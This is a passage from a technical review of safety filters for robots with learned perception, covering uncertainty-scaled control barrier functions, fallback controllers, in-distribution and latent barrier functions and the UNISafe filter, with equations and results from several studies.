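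The definition of safety also left a margin before a collision. The car leaves the safe set as soon as it points at the circle, but it can still turn away after the next scan. The circle also includes empty space around the corners of a star or a triangle.

An error in the printed equations of motion may have made the filters even more cautious. In the equations, an obstacle on the left moves towards the centre of the car's view as the car drives straight ahead, but in reality it moves further left. If the simulations used this incorrect sign, all the filters steered away harder than necessary.

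These explanations may not hold for another robot or barrier. Even for the robot and barrier tested here, 1,000 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 0.3%, at 95% confidence. For the 100 trials in fog, the limit is 3%, which is higher than the standard filter's 2% collision rate in familiar scenes. Both limits apply only to the obstacles and lighting in these tests.

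Neither experiment included an MR-CBF with a fixed margin. A constant margin of 0.44 might have kept the car as safe as SCOD did. The advantage of an adaptive margin should appear with familiar obstacles, where the margin shrinks to 0.18 and lets the car pass more closely. Yun and Azizan report only the standard filter's results for those obstacles, so the tests do not establish how much the adaptation contributes.

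### Does the error grow in proportion to the score?

The method assumes that a score three times as high means an error at most three times as large. The calibration data cannot confirm this for unfamiliar scans. SCOD's calibration scores lay between about 3.6 and 5.0 after filtering, but its mean score on unfamiliar scans was near 10.7. The ensemble's calibration scores lay between 0.007 and 0.022, but the robot applied the ratio to scores that were often 0.15 or higher.

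Making the margin proportional to the ensemble's score is also questionable in principle, because the score is a variance. If the networks' estimates spread out three times as far, the score and the margin become nine times as large, but an error that grew in proportion to the spread would need only three times the margin. If engineers had used the square root of the score and recalibrated φ to keep the margin on familiar scans at 0.20, a tenfold increase in the score would have raised the margin to about 0.6 instead of 2, which might have prevented many of the deadlocks.

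SCOD's score, as defined in the previous section, is also squared. Taking its square root would reduce its margin on unfamiliar scans from 0.44 to about 0.28, although its intervals were already too narrow. In theory, then, the change would help the other score but make SCOD's less safe.

Another difficulty is that the ensemble uses a single score to scale its intervals for both distance and angle, so it cannot widen one without widening the other. On a typical unfamiliar scan, the intervals were about ±1.8 m for distance and ±55° for angle. The distance interval was too narrow in 30% of steps, while the angle interval was almost never too narrow and was probably far too wide. The ratio between their widths comes from the errors on familiar circles, but large obstacles apparently changed the distance errors much more than the angle errors.

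Yun and Azizan acknowledge that their safety assurances depend on how well the score detects unfamiliar inputs. The deadlocks show that the assurances also depend on the score's scale.

### A barrier that has no steepest slope

Even a correct error bound would not quite make the theorem apply to this barrier, because the theorem needs Lipschitz constants. Yun and Azizan estimated them on a grid of states, as Dean and colleagues had done for the Segway. But h becomes infinitely steep as the car approaches the circle around the obstacle. Its slope with respect to distance is

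∂h/∂d = r / (d·√(d² − r²)),

and the square root goes to zero as d approaches r. For the square with 2 m sides, whose circle has a radius of 1.41 m, the slope is 0.09 radians per metre at a distance of 4 m, 0.5 at 2 m and 1.9 at 1.5 m. A finer grid would include points closer to the circle and return a larger constant, without limit. Engineers could avoid this by excluding a strip around the obstacle from the safe set.

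The constant published for the experiment, 4.00, was too small even away from the circle. In the car's filter, κ multiplies h by 4, and the angle alone gives κ(h) a slope of 4. Any slope in distance adds to this, so the true value is above 4 everywhere. It is close to 4 only far from the obstacle, and at 1.5 m from the centre of the square it is about 8.5. The margin is therefore least reliable in the last few centimetres, where an error in distance matters most.

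The definition of ATOM-CBF also places no limits on the control input, whereas the simulated car could drive at no more than 3 m/s, could not reverse and could turn only at a limited rate. With these limits, a condition that has a solution in theory may have none in practice, and the filter then has to use slack. The same slack can do more harm when κ multiplies h by a smaller number. For the car, whose κ multiplies h by 4, a sustained slack of 0.05 would let h fall to −0.0125 radians, which is less than a degree inside the forbidden range. For the four-legged robot, whose κ multiplies h by only 0.1, the same slack would let h fall to −0.5 radians, or almost 30° inside the range.

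Engineers also have to choose κ with the input limits in mind. Kim, Kee and Panagou (2025) explain in *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* that a cautious choice often preserves a solution under these limits but slows the robot down, while an aggressive one can leave the program without a solution. An adaptive margin makes this choice harder because a κ that suits a margin of 0.18 may not suit a margin of 2.

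### Handing over to a fallback controller

A safety margin that keeps growing can leave the controller with no acceptable command. A deadlocked car is stationary but may still have to clear a junction, and a drone is in the air. An alternative is to stop using the network's estimate and switch to a fallback controller.

Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, detected novel images with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its training images and usually reconstructs unfamiliar ones badly. When an image was novel, their robot reverted to a safe prior behaviour. In familiar types of environment, it used its deep network and drove 50% faster than a safe baseline policy. In new types, it could collect training data safely. Richter and Roy chose the autoencoder partly because they doubted that ensembles and similar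 methods give accurate uncertainty estimates far from the training data. But according to *Fare* (2025), which deals with failures in learned visual navigation, autoencoders often raise alarms too readily because they learn from observations without considering the robot's actions.

A further problem is that an unfamiliar image, or even a large perception error, does not always lead to an accident. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, showed this with TaxiNet, the aircraft-taxiing network from the SCOD tests. They computed the positions and headings from which the aircraft would leave the runway within ten seconds. In some of these dangerous states, an ensemble of five networks produced similar but wrong estimates, and its estimates differed in some harmless states near the centre of the range. SCOD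 did better but also missed part of the dangerous region. Some large errors did no harm because the aircraft corrected its course later, while some small ones built up until it left the runway.

They therefore trained a classifier to recognise images that lead to such failures, using 240,000 simulated images from three runways. They set its threshold with the conformal rule, aiming to catch 99.5% of failure images. It caught 99.2% on average when tested on evening images, which were missing from the training data, from a set of runways that included two new ones. At one of the new runways, it classified only about 71% of images correctly. It missed almost no failures there, so nearly all its mistakes were false alarms that would have triggered the fallback unnecessarily.

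Chakraborty and colleagues tried two fallbacks. One replaced the network's estimate with a noisy position and heading of the kind that GPS can provide, so it needed a second sensor that the unusual light could not affect. The other, which needed no position, reduced the aircraft's speed by 0.01 m/s for every image that raised an alarm, until the images looked safe again or the aircraft stopped. This second fallback reduced the share of starting states that ended off the runway from 25.75% to 14.83%. Gentle braking is one likely reason for the remaining failures. At 25 images per second and a speed of 5 m/s, the aircraft needs 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop, even if every image raises an alarm.

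Stopping is also safe only where the robot can stay. Richter, Vega-Brown and Roy point out in earlier work on high-speed navigation that a planner can guarantee safety only if its trajectories are known to be collision-free for all time. Planners often meet this requirement by always keeping an emergency stop or a circling pattern available. Before its perception fails, the robot must have confirmed that the space for this manoeuvre is free.

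Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, build this requirement into the controller. They assume that some measurements, such as a drone's orientation and velocity, stay accurate when the network fails and the drone's position is unknown. Engineers define a recovery set of states in which the robot can remain safe using only those measurements. At every step, the controller plans a normal route and a fallback route that ends in the recovery set, and both must begin with the same command. If an alarm sounds at the next step, the robot already has a plan it can follow without the network.

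The safe fallback depends on the task. In one of their simulations, a drone was landing by camera, and the safe response to a failure was to climb. In another, a drone had to cross a road inside a restricted area, and the safe response was to land on either side of the road but never on it. Their controller slowed the drone before the road and crossed only after finding a fallback route to the far side. A comparison controller, which looked for a fallback only after the failure, had to crash-land on the road. Both simulations assumed perfect failure detection.

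For a real alarm, Sinha and colleagues set the threshold from recorded runs in which the perception error exceeded its permitted bound. With a chosen risk δ and K recorded failures, the probability of missing a failure is at most

δ + 1/(K + 1) + TV.

TV is the total variation distance, which measures, from 0 to 1, how much the failures in operation differ from the recorded ones. With 99 recorded failures and δ = 4%, the bound is 5% if the two kinds of failure are alike. The bound holds for any uncertainty score, although a poor score causes more false alarms. If the recorded failures all come from rain and the robot meets fog, TV may be close to 1, and the bound then gives no useful guarantee. The fallback plan also starts from the last estimate before the alarm, so if the alarm comes too late, the robot follows a route planned from the wrong position.

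## Driving and navigation from images: a filter that keeps the robot near its training data

Castañeda and colleagues try to keep the robot from reaching states where its perception is unreliable, whereas a fallback controller takes over only after perception has become unreliable. Their in-distribution barrier function (iDBF) is a learned h that is meant to be positive for states like those in a set of safe demonstrations and negative elsewhere, so a filter that uses it steers the robot away from unfamiliar states. In two simulations with camera images, the filter cut the share of time a robot spent in collision from 47% to 0.3% and from 81% to 1.6%. The method has no safety guarantee, and it can prevent only those unfamiliar inputs that result from the robot's own movements.

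### A state learned from images

The training data are images and control inputs recorded on safe drives. The demonstrator alone decides what counts as safe, and nobody has to label positions, obstacles or failures. The drives may serve different tasks and need not be efficient, but none may include a state from which failure is inevitable.

An autoencoder compresses each image into a latent state z, a short list of numbers that replaces the physical state. Its encoder also receives the previous latent state and the previous control input, so z can carry information that a single image lacks, such as speed. The decoder reconstructs the image from z, which pushes the encoder to keep what the image shows.

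The barrier condition also requires a model of how the control input changes the state. For this, Castañeda and colleagues train a neural ordinary differential equation, in which networks supply the rate of change and a numerical solver adds it up over time:

ż = f(z) + g(z)u.

For training, the recorded drives are cut into short pieces. The equation starts at the beginning of each piece and runs forward using the recorded inputs. Training penalises differences between predicted and encoded latent states, and between predicted and recorded images, at every step. The equation is control-affine by design, so the filter is still a quadratic program, with z in place of x. Running the networks and solving the program takes less than 5 milliseconds per image.

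### A barrier trained without any failures

Another network computes h(z). Its training minimises a weighted sum of three penalties, each averaged over many examples:

[ε₁ − h(z)]⁺ for states z from the safe drives,

[ε₂ + h(z′)]⁺ for artificial unsafe states z′,

[ε₃ − ḣ(z, u) − κ(h(z))]⁺ for pairs of state and input from the safe drives.

The notation [a]⁺ means a if a is positive and zero otherwise, and each ε is a small positive margin. The penalty on z pushes h up at familiar states and is zero once h reaches ε₁. The penalty on z′ pushes h below −ε₂ at the artificial states. Together, the penalties place the boundary h = 0 at the edge of the data.

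The last penalty enforces the barrier condition. The condition requires only one suitable input at each safe state, but the penalty applies to every input the demonstrators used. This makes the filter less likely to reject those inputs, and therefore less conservative.

The artificial unsafe states are necessary because the data contain no failures. Castañeda and colleagues first train a behaviour-cloning model, which learns to imitate the demonstrators and gives a probability density over control inputs for each state. While training h, they draw random control inputs at each familiar state. If an input's density is below a threshold, they use the latent equation to predict the state one time step later, and they treat that predicted state as unsafe.

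If the demonstrators always drove straight along the middle of a corridor, turning the wheel fully to the left there has a low density. The predicted state just after such a turn therefore becomes an unsafe example, even though the car is still far from the wall. The prediction covers only one step because examples close to the data are the most useful for finding where the data ends.

### Looking further ahead than a density threshold

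A simpler filter would estimate how common the current image or the next action is in the training data and reject anything below a threshold. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) explains that this is short-sighted because a common action can still lead to a state where no common action remains.

For example, a robot might reach a junction while its filter requires every action to have a density of at least 0.1. Turning left has a density of 0.5, but the recordings stop soon after the turn, and beyond that point no action has a density above 0.01. Turning right has a density of 0.3, and the highest density available at every later step is also 0.3. The filter permits both turns, but if the robot turns left, it will soon have no permitted action.

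Kang and colleagues instead rate an action by the lowest density that the robot will encounter if it acts as well as possible afterwards:

D(x₀, u₀) = max over later inputs of min over t ≥ 0 of P(x_t, u_t),

where P is the density of the training data. Their model stores the negative logarithm of D. The left turn now scores 0.01 and the right turn 0.3, so a threshold of 0.1 rules out the left turn in time. With exact densities and dynamics, a robot that starts above the threshold can stay above it indefinitely.

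How the data is collected also matters. In one example, Kang and colleagues used a system that spirals outwards unless a controller holds it back. When the data came from random inputs centred on zero, the most common inputs were close to zero, so the system could stay among common states and inputs only in a tiny region. When the data came from a stabilising controller, the system could stay among them in most of the region that the data covered densely.

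An iDBF addresses the same problem with the barrier condition, which makes the filter start turning the car before it reaches the edge of the data. If the condition held everywhere, each familiar state would have an input that kept the car among familiar states. Castañeda and colleagues check the condition only at a finite set of training points. They state that they therefore cannot guarantee that any set is invariant, and that the filter may let the robot leave the training distribution.

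### A room with an obstacle and a corridor with corners

In the navigation test, a round robot with a radius of 1 m moved through a 10 m by 10 m room with a 4 m wide square obstacle in the middle. The filter received overhead images of the room, 64 by 64 pixels in size, and compressed them into three numbers. The training data were 5,000 two-second drives with random inputs, from which Castañeda and colleagues had removed any in which the robot collided or left the room. The nominal controller steered the robot straight toward a goal, even if the obstacle was in the way or the goal was outside the room.

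The driving test used the view from a car in a corridor with four right-angled turns. A person collected about 38 minutes of training data in 450 drives of 5 seconds each. The nominal controller drove straight ahead at 3.5 m/s, so the filter had to do all the steering at the corners.

Castañeda and colleagues compared the iDBF with two other filters. One used the behaviour-cloning model and required an input's density to be at least p. The other used an ensemble of latent dynamics models and required the variance of their predictions to stay below δ. Both picked the input closest to the nominal one from 200 random candidates. Each filter had 20 runs per test, lasting 5 seconds in the room and 50 seconds in the corridor:

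| Filter | Room: time in collision | Room: intervention | Corridor: time in collision | Corridor: intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.72% | 0 | 81.00% | 0 |
| iDBF | 0.28% | 109.2 | 1.56% | 278.1 |
| Behaviour cloning, low p | 35.60% | 85.6 | 21.94% | 713.8 |
| Behaviour cloning, middle p | 13.86% | 146.4 | 14.44% | 726.7 |
| Behaviour cloning, high p | 2.48% | 189.1 | 8.78% | 750.8 |
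| Ensemble, δ = 0.0005 | 43.92% | 150.2 | 78.74% | 28.7 |
| Ensemble, δ = 0.001 | 43.82% | 94.5 | 78.60% | 42.8 |
| Ensemble, δ = 0.002 | 42.88% | 52.7 | 81.50% | 208.9 |

The values of p were 0.32, 0.35 and 0.38 in the room and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in the corridor. Intervention is the sum of the squared changes to the nominal input. In the room, time in collision includes time when the robot's centre was outside the room. The collision percentages are shares of time, so they do not show how many runs had a collision. The iDBF's 1.56% in the corridor is about 16 seconds over all 20 runs, which could be one long scrape along a wall or many short ones.

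The iDBF had the fewest collisions in both tests. In the corridor, it also changed the commands far less than any of the behaviour-cloning filters did, which supports the argument for looking ahead. The behaviour-cloning filter even had the advantage of the true state from the simulator.

But both competing methods had a serious handicap because they applied the nominal input unchanged whenever none of the 200 candidates met the threshold. They could therefore stop filtering just when the robot was in unfamiliar surroundings. This may explain why, in the corridor, the ensemble intervened least at its strictest threshold. Choosing the most familiar candidate instead might have worked much better.

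The ensemble may have done poorly in the room for another reason. A velocity command moves this robot the same way everywhere, so models trained in free space could make similar predictions even at the edge of the obstacle. Their agreement therefore provides some information about the dynamics but little about collisions.

### Weaker results in another laboratory

Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, trained iDBFs as a baseline for their own method, the conservative CBF (CCBF). Their robot had to reach a goal without hitting a round obstacle. In one version the filter received the robot's position, and in the other it received images from above. They ran 500 trials per combination with positions and 50 with images. The nominal controllers in this table imitated either all the recorded drives or only the safe ones. Each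 cell gives the share of runs that reached the goal, followed by the share with at least one collision:

| Input and nominal controller | No filter | iDBF | CCBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, imitates all drives | 96.2% / 21.8% | 9.6% / 3.4% | 95.4% / 0% |
| Position, imitates safe drives | 93.6% / 6.4% | 7.8% / 0% | 92.8% / 0% |
| Images, imitates all drives | 98.0% / 36.0% | 96.0% / 14.0% | 86.0% / 0% |
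| Images, imitates safe drives | 92.0% / 22.0% | 98.0% / 10.0% | 94.0% / 0% |

With positions, the iDBF prevented most collisions, mainly by keeping the robot from reaching its goal. With a simple hand-written controller, it did worse, and every run ended in a collision.

Tabbara and Sibai blame the artificial unsafe states used to train the iDBF. Suppose two safe drives run side by side, 10 cm apart. A step to the right is unlikely on the left-hand path, so training marks the resulting state as unsafe. But that state lies on the right-hand path, which training marks as safe. In the image version, the drives were farther apart and the iDBF did better. The iDBF was also sensitive to the density threshold, and a poor choice could make the network assign the same value to every state.

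The CCBF replaces the "unsafe" label with a milder penalty that lowers h at states reached by random inputs. However, it had an advantage in the comparison because it also learned from recorded states labelled as unsafe, which an iDBF is designed to do without. Tabbara and Sibai also used the same general training settings for all the filters, which may not have suited the iDBF. Even so, their results cast doubt on whether the low collision rates in the original tests would be repeated on a new task without careful tuning. *V-OCBF* (2025), which also uses iDBFs as a baseline, describes the safe sets of such methods as often too conservative.

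### Shifts that the robot can and cannot avoid

The filter can prevent a distribution shift only if some control input can avoid it. For example, the car can avoid unfamiliar close-up images of a wall by keeping its distance, but it cannot clear fog by steering or braking.

In fog, the filter's behavior depends on how the encoder represents the foggy image. If the latent state falls among the familiar ones, h is positive and the filter does nothing. If it falls outside them, h is negative and the program searches for an input that makes h rise. The latent equation for how inputs change z was learned from clear images, so it may wrongly predict that a left turn will return z to the familiar states. Neither of the original simulations changed the lighting, the weather or the obstacles, so they tested only shifts that the robot could avoid.

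A robot can partly avoid some distribution shifts. It can turn its camera away from a low sun, and it may be able to back out of a patch of fog. To recover this way, though, it needs a latent model that is still roughly right outside the training data, where the model is least reliable.

Unfamiliar states are also not necessarily unsafe. If no demonstrator used the left half of an empty hall, an iDBF may keep the robot out of that half even though it is safe. Treating something unfamiliar as unsafe is correct when it is an obstacle. In *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026), a barrier learned from unlabelled expert observations correctly classified a new obstacle as unsafe, and the simulated robots never hit it.

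The opposite mistake is more dangerous. The low wall from the earlier example produces a familiar latent state, so the filter treats it like an ordinary wall that is farther away. Kang and colleagues also note that a learned model can be inaccurate even when the system stays in distribution.

### Steering a robot arm back to its demonstrations

Sun and Song (2025), in *Latent Policy Barrier*, applied the idea to robot arms that learn tasks from demonstrations. Their method borrows the image of a barrier but does not use the CBF condition. The nominal controller is a diffusion policy, a network that starts with random actions and refines them step by step into a plausible movement. Its encoder turns each camera image into a latent state z, and the OOD score is the squared distance to the nearest latent state z_NN in the demonstrations:

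δ(z) = ‖z − z_NN‖².

If the score is below a threshold, the robot follows the policy. Otherwise, a learned dynamics model predicts the latent state that the planned actions would lead to, and the last few refinement steps shift the actions to lower the predicted score. Sun and Song trained the policy only on expert demonstrations, but they trained the dynamics model on the policy's own attempts as well, including failures. The dynamics model's training data therefore includes some of the states from which the filter must bring the robot back, unlike the data for an iDBF trained only on safe drives.

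In simulation, the method raised the success rate on all five benchmarks, for example from 0.68 to 0.85 for handing a hammer from one arm to another and from 0.27 to 0.39 for hanging up a tool. On a real arm threading a belt around two pulleys, successes rose from 22 to 30 out of 40 attempts. In another real task, placing a cup on a saucer, the robot sometimes started with neither object in view. The policy alone then tended to move further in the wrong direction, while the steered robot tilted its camera down until it saw the table. This shift was avoidable in the sense used above, because moving the arm could undo it.

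If the threshold was too high, corrections came too rarely, and if it was too low, the robot could get stuck. The choice of latent space mattered even more. With an encoder trained to reconstruct images, steering did not improve performance on the hammer task, and on another task it reduced success from 0.56 to 0.47. Sun and Song argue that reconstruction alone does not produce a latent space suited to optimising actions. This problem may also affect iDBFs, whose latent states rely on reconstruction too, and Castañeda and colleagues suggest trying other training losses.

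Sun and Song measured task success, which is different from safety, and they say that the method corrects only short-term, local deviations.

### Barriers trained on labelled failures

When engineers can record failures, they can train a barrier to avoid those failures directly, rather than using unfamiliar inputs as a proxy for them. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) does this for a robot arm that has to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. People labelled images as spilled or not spilled. A network learned a margin function from these labels, and reinforcement learning inside a world model turned it into a safety value function.

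Such a value function makes a poor CBF if the margin comes from an ordinary classifier. For the car and the wall, a classifier might return 1 at a distance of 10 m, still 1 at 1.1 m, and −1 at 0.9 m. The filter compares actions by how much they change h, so braking and accelerating look equally good until the last moment. Nakamura and colleagues therefore penalise the slope of the margin on lines between safe and failed latent states, which spreads the change over a longer distance. They prove that, under certain conditions on the dynamics, the value function is at most a constant times as steep as the margin, so a smooth margin gives a smooth value function. Their simulated car shows that a steep margin can give a steep value function, but the bound doesn't prove that it always does.

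They also changed the reinforcement learning data to equal shares of cautious and task-directed runs, because a value function trained only on cautious behaviour gives poor estimates for the actions a task requires.

In a simulated driving test, their filter, LatentCBF, kept all 100 runs safe, compared with 41% without a filter. Its average correction was 45% smaller than that of a filter that switched fully to a safe policy when necessary and used the same value function. Against a switching filter with the older, steeper margin, the reduction was only about 27%. On the real arm, with 60 trials per filter, the results were:

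| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF without slope penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All the stalls with the full LatentCBF came from one of the three starting positions, where the arm lifted the bag in only 40% of trials. Nakamura and colleagues report that the filter's corrections sometimes pushed the arm into states that its policy had not seen in training. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes the same effect in robot policies that follow written instructions.

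This problem was severe in *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (Ravula and Ramesh, 2026), which planned movements for a simulated seven-joint arm in a latent space learned from joint angles and hand positions, without images. Its barrier's loss is much like the iDBF's, except that a geometric simulator labels the unsafe states. If a planned step violates the barrier condition, a formula moves it along the gradient of h just far enough to approximately satisfy the condition.

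With one fixed obstacle, 75.6% of plans reached the target without a collision, compared with 63.6% for the best of 35 settings of a collision classifier. The success rate was 83.8% with four possible obstacle positions, but it fell to 33.0% with random obstacles, compared with 70.5% for the classifier-based planner under matching conditions. Even in the fixed-obstacle test, 18% of plans hit the obstacle.

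Ravula and Ramesh trace the failure with random obstacles partly to the training data, which came from a planner that ignored obstacles. The corrected plans passed through states that those data did not cover. On average, h was already −0.28 before a correction. At the best setting, the condition then required h to rise only to about −0.26 in the next step, so the plan could remain in collision for many steps. They also suspect that 15,000 training scenarios were too few for obstacles of every size and position, but their tests do not separate the two causes. They propose collecting new training data with the corrected planner and retraining the barrier on them.

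## A robot arm playing Jenga: treating unreliable predictions as failures

Nobody can record every way a Jenga tower can fall, so a barrier trained on labelled failures will have gaps. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents UNISafe, a filter that also counts a movement as a failure when a world model cannot reliably predict its outcome. The researchers replayed 50 recorded movements that had toppled a real tower. The tower fell in 8% of replays with UNISafe and in 82% with a similar filter that does not account for uncertainty. UNISafe has no guaranteed limit on how many unreliable predictions it misses, and in simulation it often kept the arm from finishing its task in time.

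### A car that jumps out of danger

A world model encodes camera images as latent states and predicts how each action will change those states. A latent safety filter uses these predictions to check where an action leads before the robot carries it out. If the predictions make a dangerous action look safe, the filter approves it.

Seo and colleagues show this with a simulated car that drives at constant speed and can only steer. The car has to avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle, but the training data contain no drives into the rectangle. When they had the world model predict such a drive, the predicted car entered the rectangle and then reappeared in a safe place. A filter that relies on this prediction treats driving into the rectangle as safe.

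The car's position after the jump is ordinary and only the step from one state to the next is unusual, so checking whether the predicted state is familiar would not help. UNISafe therefore scores each latent state together with the action taken there. In a related test with the car, a filter that estimated how common latent states were in the training data recognised 56% of unsafe states, compared with 87% when it estimated how common pairs of state and action were.

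### The safety value function

Let ℓ(z) be a margin that is negative when the latent state z shows a failure, such as a fallen tower. Seo and colleagues learn it from labelled images. The safety value function V then satisfies the Bellman equation

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) },

where z′ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action a. The maximum assumes that the robot always chooses the safest action, and the minimum keeps the worst margin along the way. V(z) is therefore the worst margin ahead if the robot acts as safely as it can. If it is negative, no action can prevent a failure.

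If the earlier car, which needs 40 m to stop, must stay at least 1 m from a wall, then ℓ is its distance from the wall minus 1 m. At 50 m from the wall, ℓ is 49 m, but full braking leaves the car 10 m from the wall, so V is 9 m. At 20 m, ℓ is still 19 m, but V is negative because the car cannot stop in time. The Bellman equation accounts for this braking distance, which an engineer has to build into a hand-written CBF.

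An exact solution needs a grid of states, which is impossible for the arm's latent state of 1,536 numbers. Seo and colleagues approximate V by reinforcement learning on the world model's predictions, using a discounted version of the equation:

V(z) = (1 − γ)·ℓ(z) + γ·min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }.

With γ slightly below 1, repeated updates converge to a single solution close to the original one. Training also produces a fallback policy, which tries to choose the highest-value action.

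Nakamura and colleagues relate such a function to a CBF. In discrete time, B is a CBF if every state z has some action leading to a state z′ with B(z′) ≥ αB(z), where 0 ≤ α < 1. The Bellman equation implies that the safest action never lowers V, so that action satisfies the condition wherever V is non-negative. Both functions therefore define a set in which the robot can remain, and an exact V gives the largest such set.

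UNISafe computes V for the state that the nominal action would lead to. If the value is above a small threshold δ, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, it switches to the fallback policy rather than looking for the smallest safe change to the nominal action.

Switching requires checking only one action. Finding the smallest change is harder here than in a quadratic program because a world model's predictions are generally not linear in the action. Nakamura and colleagues instead search up to 7,600 sampled actions, which takes about 10 milliseconds with a network that rates each action directly. When they ran the samples through their world model, the graphics card ran out of memory at 50 samples. In their test with the bag of sweets, the search avoided many of the stalls that switching caused.

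### Disagreement about the next latent state

To measure a prediction's reliability, Seo and colleagues train an ensemble of five networks for the arm and ten for the car. Each network takes the latent state and the action and returns a Gaussian distribution p_k over the next latent state. The width of the Gaussian represents aleatoric uncertainty. The networks learn from the latent states of a finished world model, because training several world models would take a lot of computation and the latent states would keep changing while a world model was still training.

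The earlier ensemble scores used the variance of the networks' outputs. UNISafe uses the Jensen–Rényi divergence,

u = H( (1/K) Σ p_k ) − (1/K) Σ H(p_k), with H(p) = −log ∫ p(z)² dz.

K is the number of networks, and H is a Rényi entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The divergence is the spread of all the predictions pooled together minus the average spread of the individual predictions. This difference mostly reflects disagreement between the networks, which indicates epistemic uncertainty. For Gaussian predictions, the divergence has a closed-form expression that a robot can compute quickly.

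Suppose two networks' predictions of a block's position differ by 10 cm. If each network predicts a standard deviation of 2 cm, u is 0.69. If each predicts a standard deviation of 20 cm, u is only 0.03, because a 10 cm difference is not unusual with that much noise. The variance of the predicted positions is the same in both cases.

The divergence can never exceed log K, which is 1.6 for five networks, so it cannot distinguish large disagreements from very large ones. This matters less for UNISafe than it would for ATOM-CBF, which converts its score into an error margin. UNISafe mainly needs to know whether u exceeds a threshold ε. It replaces the margin ℓ with

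ℓ̃(z, u) = min{ ℓ(z), c·(ε − u) },

where c is a positive constant. The new margin is negative if the state shows a known failure or if the step leading to it was too uncertain. Seo and colleagues then solve the Bellman equation for the latent state and the uncertainty together. V becomes negative wherever the robot can no longer avoid both kinds of failure, so the fallback policy can take over before the robot reaches an unreliable prediction.

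### When the uncertainty helps

The car's true dynamics are known, so Seo and colleagues could compare the learned value function with an exact one. In one test, none of the 1,000 training drives included the failure region. UNISafe correctly classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. When ordinary ensemble variance replaced the Jensen–Rényi divergence as the score, the figures were 97% and 88%, only a modest difference in this simple system.

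In another test, the car had to avoid a round obstacle, and the training data combined 1,000 careful drives with a varying number of random ones, some of which hit the obstacle. Without any random drives, a filter that ignored uncertainty classified states no better than chance, while UNISafe had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on safe and unsafe states) of 84%. With 50 random drives, the filter that ignored uncertainty reached 84% and UNISafe reached 93%. With 500, both reached 97%. The uncertainty term therefore helped only when examples of failure were scarce.

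### A threshold that limits false alarms only

Seo and colleagues set ε by applying the conformal rule from the race-car section to whole runs. For each of the 30 Jenga calibration runs, they found the score that 90% of the steps did not exceed, and they set ε to the 28th smallest of these 30 scores. For a new run under familiar conditions, there is then at least a 90% chance that no more than 10% of the steps score above ε.

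The calibration data contain no unfamiliar steps, so the rule cannot limit how many unfamiliar steps the filter misses. An ensemble that always returned the same score would satisfy the guarantee but never raise an alarm. On the car, raising ε by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states recognised from 95% to 43%, while lowering it by 0.3 reduced the share of safe states recognised from 93% to 85%. The calibrated threshold worked well in this test, but confirming that required a comparison with the exact value function.

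Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers only familiar data, but they argue that a step that scores above the threshold is reliably out of distribution because familiar steps rarely score so high. This does not follow if unfamiliar steps are even rarer than high-scoring familiar ones. For example, if 1% of 10,000 steps are unfamiliar and all of them raise an alarm, as do 5% of the familiar steps, the robot gets 100 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

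*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) calibrates on dangerous actions instead, much as Sinha and colleagues set their fallback alarm from recorded perception failures. In Mootz and colleagues' simulation, a ball rolls through a maze, and an action is a hazard if the ball touches a wall or a block during the action or while braking afterwards. They set the filter's threshold at the 11th lowest danger score among 598 recorded hazards. The filter then has at most a 2% chance of accepting a new hazard, provided that the new hazard is exchangeable with the recorded ones.

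However, nobody has recorded hazards from the purple region, and the 2% is only an average over all hazards. One of the filters met it but still accepted 15% of the hazards caused by the block, because its latent state did not represent the block's position.

### From a stack of three blocks to a Jenga tower

In the main simulation, a Franka robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while the top block came to rest on the bottom one. The world model learned from 3,000 runs, some of which failed. The nominal controller was either a policy trained with Dreamer, a reinforcement-learning method based on a world model, or a diffusion policy that imitated successful runs. In a harder version, the blocks varied in size, weight and friction. LatentSafe is the same kind of filter without the uncertainty term. Each cell gives the shares of runs that ended in success, in failure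 and in a timeout:

| Policy and blocks | No filter | LatentSafe | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer, standard | 58% / 41% / 1% | 68% / 30% / 1% | 72% / 20% / 8% |
| Diffusion, standard | 52% / 44% / 4% | 42% / 51% / 7% | 57% / 15% / 28% |
| Dreamer, varied | 48% / 52% / 0% | 51% / 49% / 0% | 64% / 22% / 14% |
| Diffusion, varied | 17% / 58% / 25% | 18% / 62% / 20% | 38% / 31% / 31% |

UNISafe had the fewest failures and the most successes in every row. With the diffusion policy, LatentSafe led to more failures than using no filter, which fits the concern that overoptimistic predictions can make a fallback policy dangerous.

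With the diffusion policy and standard blocks, UNISafe reduced failures by 29 percentage points, but timeouts rose by 24 points and successes by only 5. The world model was trained on runs of the Dreamer policy, so the diffusion policy's movements may have been less like the training data.

The choice of uncertainty score affected how often the arm timed out. In the test with Dreamer and standard blocks, UNISafe failed in 20% of runs and timed out in 8%, while a version that used ordinary ensemble variance failed in 18% and timed out in 28%. Seo and colleagues attribute the extra caution to aleatoric uncertainty, which the variance does not separate from epistemic uncertainty.

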